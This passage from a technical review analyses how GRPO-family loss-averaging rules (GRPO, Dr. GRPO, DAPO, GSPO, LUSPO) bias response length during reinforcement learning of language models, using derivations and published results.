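This is the policy gradient for a reward of $(R-p)/|o|$ instead of $R$, with the baseline $p$ held at its current value. A baseline normally cancels out of the expected gradient, but this one doesn't, because $p/|o|$ differs between responses. A correct response receives $(1-p)/|o|$, which is largest when the response is short, and a wrong one receives $-p/|o|$, which is closest to zero when the response is long.

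Now apply the idealized update from the earlier discussion of interactions, with step size $\eta$. Suppose that correctness is unrelated to length, so that correct and wrong responses have the same average length $\ell$ and the same average inverse length $h$ (the mean of $1/|o|$). To first order, the average lengths change by

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{correct}} \approx -\eta\,(1-p)(\ell h - 1), \qquad \Delta \ell_{\text{wrong}} \approx +\eta\, p\,(\ell h - 1).$$

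The product $\ell h$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when every response has the same length. When lengths vary, correct responses therefore shorten and wrong ones lengthen, as Liu and colleagues say. For example, if lengths of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely, $\ell$ is 250, $h$ is 0.00625 and $\ell h - 1$ is 0.5625. At an accuracy of one half, correct responses then shorten by $0.28\eta$ tokens and wrong ones lengthen by the same amount.

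At 10% accuracy, correct responses shorten by $0.51\eta$ and wrong ones lengthen by $0.056\eta$. Because there are nine wrong responses for every correct one, the two changes cancel, as they do at any accuracy, and the average length stays the same.

When correctness is related to length, the change in the overall average is the covariance of $|o|$ with $(R-p)/|o|$. Multiplying the two gives $R-p$, whose mean is zero, and what remains is

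$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[|o|] \approx -\eta\;\mathbb{E}[|o|]\;\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(R, \frac{1}{|o|}\right).$$

With a constant divisor $C$, the change is $(\eta/C)\operatorname{Cov}(R,|o|)$. Under either rule, average length drifts only if the reward is related to length, so the divisor's effect on it is an interaction with the reward. (A reward drawn at random has no such relation, and the expected drift is zero.)

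Dividing by a constant and dividing by each response's length, as GRPO does, can move the average length in opposite directions. Suppose half the responses are correct and have 300 tokens each, a quarter are wrong quick guesses of 100 tokens, and a quarter are wrong rambling attempts of 700. Wrong responses average 400 tokens, so a constant divisor lowers the overall average, by $0.07\eta$ if the constant is the mean length of 350. GRPO raises it by $0.21\eta$ because it penalizes the quick guesses seven times as heavily as the rambling attempts, and most of the probability that the guesses lose goes to the 300-token correct responses. A base model that sometimes answers immediately and sometimes runs on to the token limit would fit this pattern, and GRPO's length divisor would raise its average length.

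If wrong responses are longer than correct ones, GRPO reduces the average length, and it may do so faster than a constant divisor would. GRPO also tends to create this gap, since it lengthens wrong responses and shortens correct ones. The bias can therefore eventually work against growth in average length, at least in the idealized update.

Two papers link the bias to accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set increases length because the policy produces more wrong responses. The calculation doesn't show that the divisor alone would cause this, since a harder question brings more wrong responses but a smaller penalty for each. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also links the bias to accuracy, but adds that positive and negative contributions roughly balance in a GRPO step, so the bias has little effect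 there. In the calculation, the balance is exact if correctness is unrelated to length.

The size of the bias depends on how much length varies among responses to the same question. For moderate variation, $\ell h - 1$ is roughly the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports that, at the start of training, this coefficient within questions was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The squares are 1.21 and 0.20, so the divisor should act several times as strongly on the base model. The approximation is crude at 1.10, but the difference is large. It also suggests that the bias is strongest in experiments on base models, like the ones that made it well known.

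The idealized update can lengthen wrong responses and shorten correct ones independently, but a real policy cannot reliably distinguish the two while generating them. If training teaches it to continue longer whenever a response is going badly, it will also lengthen some responses that end up correct. The exact cancellation may then fail in either direction, and the effect could be large.

### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

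Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on competition problems from the MATH training set. They used the prompt from DeepSeek-R1, which asks the model to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. A program checked each response's final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. One run used GRPO and the other used Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate, instead of the response's length, and leaves the advantage as $R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$. They tested both policies during training on five mathematics benchmarks.

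Response length rose along with reward in both runs. Under GRPO it kept rising after reward growth slowed, while under Dr. GRPO it levelled off. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the lengths as numbers.

Responses also grew longer under Dr. GRPO, which has no length divisor, so the divisor can't have caused that growth and presumably didn't cause all of the growth under GRPO either. Longer reasoning may have helped the policy earn rewards, and the prompt may also have played a part. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a related model, averaged 33.1% on the benchmarks with no template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Early training therefore partly restores an ability that the prompt has disrupted, and responses could easily change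 length during that recovery.

The divisor explanation best fits the later part of the GRPO run, when length rises but reward barely does. If longer reasoning were producing the rewards, we would expect length and reward to slow down together. The match need not be exact, because a policy can learn to check its work at greater length without getting many more answers right. But the Dr. GRPO run reached similar accuracy without the extra tokens, so most of them probably didn't improve accuracy.

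A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which is much weaker at mathematics. Plain Llama gained little from reinforcement learning, ending at 6.8% on the benchmarks. With further pretraining on mathematical text before reinforcement learning, it ended at 14.8%, and with still more pretraining on questions joined to their answers, it ended at 20.7%. Liu and colleagues also compared the two optimizers on a Llama model. GRPO raised accuracy and length together, but much of the growth in length disappeared with Dr. GRPO. They write only that the growth "might be due to the optimization bias", though it could easily be read as long reasoning emerging in Llama.

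### PPO code and R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues read the code of five open-source projects and found that all five divide the PPO loss by response length, although PPO's objective has no length divisor. Three of the projects are general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl), and two are R1-Zero replications (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). The growing responses reported in R1-Zero replications that used PPO therefore don't necessarily count against an explanation based on GRPO's length divisor.

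They suspect that the habit of averaging the loss over tokens comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length. Averaging there only divides by a constant and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by the length of each response, which varies. This mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO, so some older RLHF runs with PPO may contain it too. The software behind those runs needs checking before they can be treated as tests of the published PPO objective.

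The function that Liu and colleagues flag in their audit does not always bias training by response length, because the calling code chooses the axis along which the function counts tokens. If the code averages within each response, each token is weighted as in GRPO. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, they all get the same weight, which removes the bias between short and long responses in that batch. The two calls look almost identical, so it is worth checking which one a given version of a library makes. PPO's advantages also vary from token to token, so the calculation for GRPO applies only roughly to PPO.

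The evidence that a length divisor made R1-Zero's own responses longer is weaker than often assumed. DeepSeek's formula for that run doesn't include one. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, on 500 MATH questions. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, so the ratio of wrong to correct barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.65.

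A bias that shortens correct responses and lengthens wrong ones should have widened that ratio. The comparison is confounded because training turned most of the wrong answers into correct ones. This moved harder questions, which tend to need longer responses, into the correct group and raised its average length. Liu and colleagues also suggest question difficulty as the reason wrong responses are longer. But only an extreme shift in the mix of questions could hide a shortening of correct responses behind an eightfold increase. Either something else caused most of R1-Zero's growth in length, or the pressure to lengthen wrong responses affected correct ones almost as much.

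### Separating the two divisors

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a question's rewards, which changes how much each question counts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $k$ correct responses out of $G$, this standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses the methods in terms of $\sigma$ and $\Delta s$, the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong responses. A question contributes $\sigma\,\Delta s$ to the update with the division and $\sigma^2\,\Delta s$ without it. Dr. GRPO therefore gives less relative weight to very hard and very easy questions, which could shift average length even if the length divisor were left in place.

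Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the division by $\sigma$ separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A response earned 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct expression. Their standard runs leave out the division by $\sigma$. When they put it back and changed nothing else, responses lengthened faster and remained longer than in the standard runs. A Llama model showed the same effect.

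They then traced the growth to wrong responses with two more runs, both with the division. One run kept only the positive advantages and set the rest to zero, and its response lengths followed those of the run without the division. The other kept only the negative advantages, and its lengths followed those of the run with the division. Early in training the policy solves no puzzles, so rewards are 0 or 0.1, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes the advantages up to twenty times larger by the paper's estimate. Large negative updates lower the probability of every token in a bad response, including the token that ends it. The policy learned not to stop, and the extra text it wrote after giving its answer contained no reasoning.

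Dr. GRPO's shorter responses could therefore be partly due to no longer dividing by $\sigma$. This effect should be weaker in Liu and colleagues' runs because they gave no partial reward for formatting. With rewards of 0 and 1 in a group of sixteen, dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges the advantages only two to four times. The published results don't show how much of the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO comes from this change and how much comes from removing length normalization.

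*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tests the changes one at a time, training a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on grade-school mathematics. One version replaces the length divisor with a constant, and another also drops the division by $\sigma$. Hou compares the versions by accuracy, not length, so the results don't show how each change affects length. After 80 steps, four modified versions of GRPO had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with its two seeds, and standard GRPO scored 52.6% with the one seed used as a reference. These differences are about as large as those between seeds, so in short runs on a small model neither divisor appears to matter much for accuracy.

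Nohara and colleagues come closer to isolating the length divisor. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging within each response, and with an alternative that averages over all the tokens in a group. Both versions divide the advantages by $\sigma$. With GRPO's averaging, wrong responses became much longer than correct ones, and training was unstable. The distilled model, whose response lengths varied less within each question, trained stably under the same rule. Both results agree with the calculation. Like Liu and colleagues, they attribute the gap to too little suppression of long wrong responses.

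A failed replication in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method for shortening responses, which samples sixteen responses per question and trains only on the eight shortest. On both models they tried, responses got longer than without the method. They guess that long wrong responses were no longer penalized at all. If so, the method went further than GRPO, which penalizes them only lightly, and length increased even though the policy learned only from the shorter correct responses.

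### Seeds and step size

Liu and colleagues don't state how many random seeds they used, and the curves may come from one run per method. This matters because response length in small models varies from seed to seed. In Hou's standard configuration, average length grew from 107 to 136 tokens with one seed and from 106 to 126 with the other, so the first increase was about 45% larger.

Park and colleagues saw runs diverge more with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. The model often learned to get the 0.1 reward for formatting without reasoning, and its responses became much shorter. In some runs it later began to reason again, but in others it never did, so a single pair of runs on that task could have given almost any result. It is somewhat reassuring that Liu and colleagues' reward has no formatting component to exploit and that the results for their two models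 point in the same direction.

Dr. GRPO may also have taken smaller steps than GRPO. Suppose the token limit is 3,000 and responses average 600 tokens. Dividing by the limit instead of the response's length makes the gradient about five times smaller. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so no longer dividing by it at least halves the gradient again. Under plain gradient descent, this would be equivalent to using a tenth of GRPO's learning rate or less, so we would expect length to drift more slowly. Liu and colleagues mention in a caption that dividing by other constants also works but changes the size of the gradient.

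Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that largely removes this problem. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, Adam's $m$ shrinks tenfold and its $v$ a hundredfold, so the step stays the same as long as the small constant $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Hou uses the same property to explain why noise in the rewards did little harm. The property holds only when every gradient is scaled by the same factor. As responses lengthen under GRPO, its gradient shrinks relative to Dr. GRPO's, and Adam adjusts with a delay. Many training programs also cap the size of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and the cap could reduce the gradient in one run but not the other.

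Liu and colleagues give such settings only in their published code. Their two methods reached similar accuracy, which makes a tenfold difference in effective step size unlikely. A moderate difference would be harder to detect, because smaller steps would also reduce drift after the reward levels off, which is when the two length curves separate. A GRPO run with a lower learning rate would have been an easy way to rule this out.

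### Training on correct responses only

If wrong responses drive the growth in length, training only on correct responses shouldn't make responses longer. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), which mainly argues that GRPO amounts to a form of repeated supervised fine-tuning, compares this kind of training with GRPO. At each step the policy samples responses, a program sorts them into correct and wrong, and training raises the log-probability of the correct ones. A second version also lowers the log-probability of the wrong ones, with equal weight. Both versions skip questions on which all the responses are correct or all are wrong.

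The length experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown puzzles, with five responses per puzzle and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The policies behaved as follows on test puzzles over 300 steps.

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct only | roughly constant length | about as long as correct ones | 53.6% |
| Trained on both kinds | slightly longer | shorter at first, then much longer | 65.9% |
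| GRPO | slightly longer | shorter at first, then much longer | 71.4% |

Training on wrong responses evidently made responses longer, and almost all the growth was in responses that failed. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth comes from spreading the advantage evenly over a response's tokens and scaling it by length. They present this as the main cause of longer responses under GRPO, rather than the model learning to reflect, as DeepSeek proposed.

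Their experiment can't support that much, because no run removes the length divisor. Including wrong responses introduces negative updates as well as the divisor's smaller per-token penalty for long mistakes, and Park and colleagues found that negative updates can lengthen responses by making the policy less likely to stop. Spreading the advantage evenly across tokens also isn't a bias in itself. When the only reward comes at the end, the exact policy gradient gives every token of a response the same weight, and only the division by length distorts it.

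Samineni and colleagues trained one version on both correct and wrong responses, and their printed formula for it seems to lack the length divisor. The formula gives both kinds of response weights that don't depend on length. If the code follows that formula, wrong responses grew longer without length normalization, and the experiment counts against the explanation it is meant to support. However, the text describes the same version as subject to length scaling, so it is unclear whether the training used the divisor.

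The mix of puzzles may also explain part of the pattern. At the end of training, a policy's wrong responses come from the puzzles it still can't solve. GRPO failed 29% of the test puzzles, while the policy trained on correct responses failed 46%, so the puzzles GRPO failed were probably harder on average and may have required longer searches. Comparing response lengths on the puzzles that all three policies failed would remove this difference.

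Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) indirectly provide part of the missing comparison in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on only correct responses or only wrong ones, then repeated both runs with Liu and colleagues' correction for length bias. They report accuracy for these runs but not response length. However, they tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens, and a model that needs long responses should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of competition problems.

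| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only, GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Correct only, GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong only, bias removed | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct only, bias removed | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Removing the length bias narrowed the gap in accuracy lost to a token limit between the two kinds of training, from 1.5 to 1.2 points on AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC. The policies trained on wrong responses still depended more on long outputs. These differences are small, and accuracy lost to a token limit is a poor proxy for length. They weakly suggest that the length divisor explains less than half of the effect that training on wrong responses has on length, at least in a model whose responses to a given question already vary little in length.

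## Other averaging rules that move length in different directions

In the Dr. GRPO comparison, responses were shorter without the length divisor. A year later, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* removed a length divisor from a related optimizer, GSPO, and responses got longer. So removing a length divisor does not always stop responses from growing longer. The effect depends on which responses remain in the update after clipping, and on whether longer answers to the training questions receive higher rewards.

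### Four rules and their first update

Let $U_i = \ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|o_i|}$ be the sum of GRPO's clipped token terms over response $i$, without the KL penalty, and let $N = |o_1| + \dots + |o_G|$ be the number of tokens in the group. Three of the rules differ only in the divisor:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{U_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{U_G}{|o_G|}\right), \qquad J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{U_1 + \dots + U_G}{N}, \qquad J_{\text{const}} = \frac{U_1 + \dots + U_G}{GC}.$$

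GRPO averages the token losses within each response. DAPO, ByteDance's training recipe, averages them over all the tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides their sum by a constant $C$. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, selects prompts during training and penalizes overlong responses, so a comparison between DAPO and GRPO usually changes more than the averaging rule.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response,

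$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big).$$

When we take the gradient, the exponent $1/|o_i|$ becomes a factor that divides by the response's length, even though the objective has no explicit length divisor. On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so each rule multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a simple factor.

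| Rule | Factor on the first update |
|---|---|
| GRPO | $\hat A_i / (G\lvert o_i\rvert)$ |
| GSPO | $\hat A_i / (G\lvert o_i\rvert)$ |
| DAPO | $\hat A_i / N$ |
| Constant divisor | $\hat A_i / (GC)$ |

GRPO and GSPO make the same first update on each batch. Any difference between them comes from the later updates on that batch, when the ratios have moved away from 1.

Within one group, DAPO's averaging gives responses the same relative weights as a constant divisor does, but the two rules weight questions differently. If responses to one question average 200 tokens and responses to another average 2,000, DAPO's rule gives each log-probability in the first group ten times the weight of one in the second, while a constant divisor weights them equally. Some code averages over the whole batch instead of the group, which removes this difference.

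It is often unclear which rule a "GRPO" run used. *QLPO* (2026) writes the GRPO objective with token averaging and notes that this is the default in verl, a popular training library. Practical advice also conflicts. When responses keep growing but accuracy stays flat, the guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends switching to averaging within each response, but Dr. GRPO removed that rule to treat the same symptom.

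### Length collapse under GSPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything but the loss the same. Responses grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. They then multiplied each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|\,\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big).$$

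The extra factor cancels the $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient, so LUSPO's first update on each batch is the same as it would be with a constant divisor. With this change, the vision-language model's responses no longer collapsed. The responses of two text models trained on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics questions with integer answers, lengthened faster under LUSPO than under GSPO. The table gives their average validation length and average accuracy (over four benchmarks for the first model and two for the second).

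| | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens, 37.3% | 3,940 tokens, 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens, 68.0% | 11,014 tokens, 80.0% |

The run with the longer responses was more accurate here, by 4 and 12 points, but not in the Dr. GRPO comparison.

The paper attributes the collapse to clipping, which in GSPO drops whole responses from the update rather than single tokens as in GRPO. The runs also set the upper clipping limit slightly further from 1 than the lower one ($\epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.002$, $\epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.0025$). A wrong response is dropped when its ratio falls below 0.998, while a correct one stays in until its ratio passes 1.0025. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, clipping therefore removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses dominate the remaining update, and among those a length divisor favours the short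 ones.

The idealized update from the previous section supports this reasoning. As before, let $p$ be the accuracy, $\ell$ the average length and $h$ the average inverse length, and assume that correctness is unrelated to length. Suppose clipping leaves a share $k_+$ of the correct responses in the update and a share $k_-$ of the wrong ones, whatever their length. With a length divisor, the average length changes by

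$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[|o|] \approx -\eta\,p(1-p)(k_+ - k_-)(\ell h - 1).$$

If clipping removes the same share of correct and wrong responses, average length does not change, because the effects cancel as they did earlier for GRPO. If it removes a larger share of wrong responses, average length falls. For example, suppose lengths of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely, accuracy is one half, and clipping keeps 90% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones. Average length then falls by $0.04\eta$ tokens. With a constant divisor, average length does not change, whatever shares of correct and wrong responses clipping keeps.

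The Dr. GRPO and LUSPO results can both be right. The divisor protects long wrong responses and favours short correct ones. In the Dr. GRPO comparison, the visible effect of removing it was on the wrong responses. Under GSPO, clipping had presumably excluded many of those already, so removing the divisor mainly ended the pressure towards short correct ones. This explains why responses stopped shrinking, but not why they grew under LUSPO. Either longer attempts at the same question must have been right more often, or something outside the calculation must have made responses longer.

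*ReSPO* (2026) describes another way in which GSPO depends on length. GSPO's ratio is the full probability ratio raised to the power $1/|o_i|$, so it corrects less for an outdated policy as responses get longer. If every token has become 0.1% more probable, the full ratio is about 1.11 for a 100-token response and 2.72 for a 1,000-token response, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects response length.

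The clipping explanation is untested, because the LUSPO paper doesn't report how many correct and wrong responses were clipped. A simple test would be to update only once on each batch. All ratios would then be 1, GSPO would be identical to GRPO, and the collapse should disappear if clipping causes it.

The GRPO and GSPO runs may also not have been well matched. The paper lists only one pair of clipping limits. If GRPO used them too, its clipping range was about a hundred times narrower than the usual 0.2. The training mostly ran on verl, and if the GRPO run kept verl's default of token averaging, it had no per-response divisor, although the paper's formula includes one. The two runs would then differ in the divisor as well as in the ratio.

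Step size also complicates the comparison of GSPO with LUSPO. LUSPO multiplies by length, which makes the raw gradient thousands of times larger. Adam cancels most of that difference, but a cap on gradient size may have affected the two runs differently, and part of LUSPO's faster growth in response length could come from faster training.

### Averaging rules without clipping

Nohara and colleagues trained some policies with per-response averaging and others with token averaging. They followed DAPO's configuration but made only one update per batch of responses, so clipping never acted, and they switched off its penalty for overlong responses.

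Token averaging alone did not keep responses short. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right. Nohara and colleagues also trained versions with a length penalty that is stronger on easy questions,

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \beta\,|o|\,\max\big(\operatorname{acc}(q),\, 1/G\big),$$

where $\operatorname{acc}(q)$ is the policy's current accuracy on the question. With $\beta = 0$ this is the plain token-averaging run. The best penalized version wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right.

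Here accuracy was higher at roughly half the length, whereas LUSPO's policies gave longer responses and were more accurate. Accuracy seems to rise with length and then fall. Nohara and colleagues tested several kinds of penalty and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in many of their combinations of model and benchmark. For policies beyond the peak, the most common answer to a question was still right more often as length grew, but individual responses differed from it more. A rule that lengthens responses can therefore help or hurt accuracy depending on where the policy starts, and better accuracy is poor evidence that a rule has no length bias.

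### Training data as a cause

The collapse under GSPO also depended on the training questions. The vision-language model's responses shrank when it trained only on ViRL39K, which has questions about charts, diagrams, science and social science. Still using GSPO, Liu, Yin and colleagues then mixed in DAPO-MATH-17K, adding a blank image to every mathematics question, and responses grew. The researchers attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics questions require.

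On the mixture, LUSPO's responses were still consistently longer than GSPO's. So in these runs, whether GSPO's responses grew or shrank depended on the data, and the loss affected response length in either case. The data affect length through the reward, by changing which responses are correct.

The curves show average length over all training questions, so the growth may have come only from the mathematics questions while answers about charts kept shrinking. Separate curves for the two datasets would show whether this happened. The mixture could also have affected length by changing the policy's accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that wrong answers push length up under PPO as well as GRPO, and that correct answers push it down.

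GRPO does not reliably lengthen responses either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, it drove response length almost to zero as the policy learned to earn the outcome reward with terse answers and no written reasoning. When a model can solve a task without reasoning, an outcome reward provides little incentive for longer responses.

In object detection, a longer output lists more objects. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) argues that shorter lists more often had positive advantages early in training, and that GRPO's length divisor strengthened the resulting push towards listing too few objects. The paper recommends a constant divisor, but in the idealized update that alone would not reverse the push, because a constant divisor also shortens outputs as long as shorter ones score better.

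### Coupling between sign and length

Token averaging removes GRPO's length divisor, but some papers see a new bias in the result. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, separate a group into its $k$ correct and $G-k$ wrong responses, with average lengths $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the token-averaged objective is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\Big(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\Big),$$

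where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms on the two sides with the advantage taken out. If wrong responses are twice as long as correct ones, their side gets twice the weight. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. Averaging within each response removes the factors $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$, but then each token of a long response counts for less.

Wrong responses are usually longer than correct ones. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes the reasons as debated and cites evidence that the pattern is stronger in DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, both trained with GRPO or a variant, than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models differ in nearly everything else, so this is weak evidence that GRPO strengthens the pattern.

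*EviRover* (2026) objects to token averaging for agents, whose attempts at a task vary widely in length, partly because a few long attempts can get much of the weight. Suppose one attempt in a group of sixteen has 10,000 tokens and the others have 1,000 each. The long attempt then gets 40% of the weight. By the usual formula $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is an attempt's share of the weight, the group is worth about 5.4 equally weighted attempts instead of sixteen.

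Huang and colleagues propose averaging the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately and then combining the two averages in proportion to the number of responses:

$$J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_+ + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_-.$$

They compared this balanced rule with the two standard ones on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, keeping everything else as in DAPO. Each run had 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and sixteen responses per prompt. The table shows average percent accuracy on six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the last step.

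| | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

The paper interprets these results as showing that token averaging works better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging works better for Qwen3-1.7B. It attributes the difference to response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, which makes per-response averaging hurt more, and Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between correct and wrong responses, which makes token averaging hurt more. This explanation is plausible, but the results don't clearly show that the better rule depends on the model. Token averaging had the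 higher peak in three of the four settings, and per-response averaging finished higher in three of the four. Most of the peak differences are below one point, and the table has no error bars.

Huang and colleagues also offer the loss curves as evidence. The loss on Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted well above zero with token averaging and stayed close to zero with the other two rules. This confirms that wrong responses were longer, but it is weak evidence of harm. When every ratio is 1, the token-averaged loss is $-\sum_i \hat A_i |o_i| / N$, which is +0.33 for eight correct responses averaging 500 tokens and eight wrong ones averaging 1,000. Per-response averaging gives exactly zero, because the advantages sum to zero. The curve therefore measures the length gap, and a loss above zero doesn't mean the gradient is wrong.

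The coupling is part of the exact policy gradient, which counts every token of a long response at full weight. One paper calls the coupling a bias, but another uses it to keep the gradient unbiased.

The coupling also doesn't lengthen responses by itself. *Cliff* (2026) derives that the net pressure on length has the same sign as the difference between correct and wrong responses' average lengths, so a policy whose wrong responses are longer will shorten. The paper states this for GRPO, but it matches the earlier calculation for a constant divisor. GRPO's own divisor can break the rule, as in the earlier example of quick guesses and rambling attempts. Balanced averaging changes the size of the push but never its direction in the idealized update. The average length changes by

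$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\ell\,(\bar T_+ - \bar T_-)}{\bar T_+\bar T_-},$$

and the sign again depends only on which side is longer.

### Whether any rule can be neutral

A controlled comparison needs a reference rule, and papers often present their own rule as the one without a length bias. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) mentions a study by Ding and others on whether a correct gradient is compatible with neutrality towards length, for different classes of policies and under explicit realizability assumptions. A small calculation shows how these two properties can conflict.

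Suppose a rule multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the reward and by a weight $w(|o|)$. Leave out the baseline. Two definitions then seem reasonable:

- The rule is *unbiased* if its expected update points in the direction of the gradient of expected reward, for every possible reward.
- The rule is *length-invariant* if a response's token weights add up to the same total at every length, apart from the reward. This requires $|o|\,w(|o|)$ to be constant.

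Take a prompt with one correct answer of 100 tokens and another of 400, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and give every other response a reward of 0. The gradient of expected reward is $\nabla\pi_1 + \nabla\pi_2$. The rule's expected update is

$$w(100)\,\nabla\pi_1 + w(400)\,\nabla\pi_2.$$

If the policy can change the two probabilities independently, these point in the same direction only when $w(100) = w(400)$. Length invariance requires $w(100) = 4\,w(400)$, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

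The conflict disappears if all responses have the same length, or if the policy's parameters always move the two probabilities together. A theorem of this kind therefore depends on assumptions about which response probabilities a policy can produce. It does not show how large the bias is in a real network, where the probabilities of different responses are partly tied.

A baseline makes the bias of a length divisor easier to see. *TSBPO* (2026) gives an example with two possible responses, of lengths one and two, that both earn zero reward. Let $q$ be the probability of the longer one and $b > 0$ a baseline. Without a divisor, the expected update is zero. Dividing by length makes it $\tfrac{b}{2}\nabla q$, which raises the probability of the longer response although both earn the same reward. In GRPO, the baseline for this prompt would be zero, so the bias would not appear. It arises when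 the baseline is positive because it comes from other prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

"Neutral" could also mean that average length doesn't drift when the reward has nothing to do with length. In the idealized update, a constant divisor satisfies this definition, and so does GRPO's divisor without clipping, even though GRPO lengthens wrong responses and shortens correct ones. An unbiased rule is a good control for testing whether the loss adds pressure on length beyond that of the reward, but it can still change length when the task's reward is related to length. Calling Dr. GRPO or LUSPO "unbiased" is fair in the first sense, at least for the first update on a batch, and misleading in the others.

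Noise is a third consideration. He, Luo and colleagues point out in *ΔL Normalization* that large variation in response length makes gradients noisy and training unstable, and they look for an averaging rule that addresses this. An unbiased rule can still be a worse choice for a short training run if its updates are noisy.

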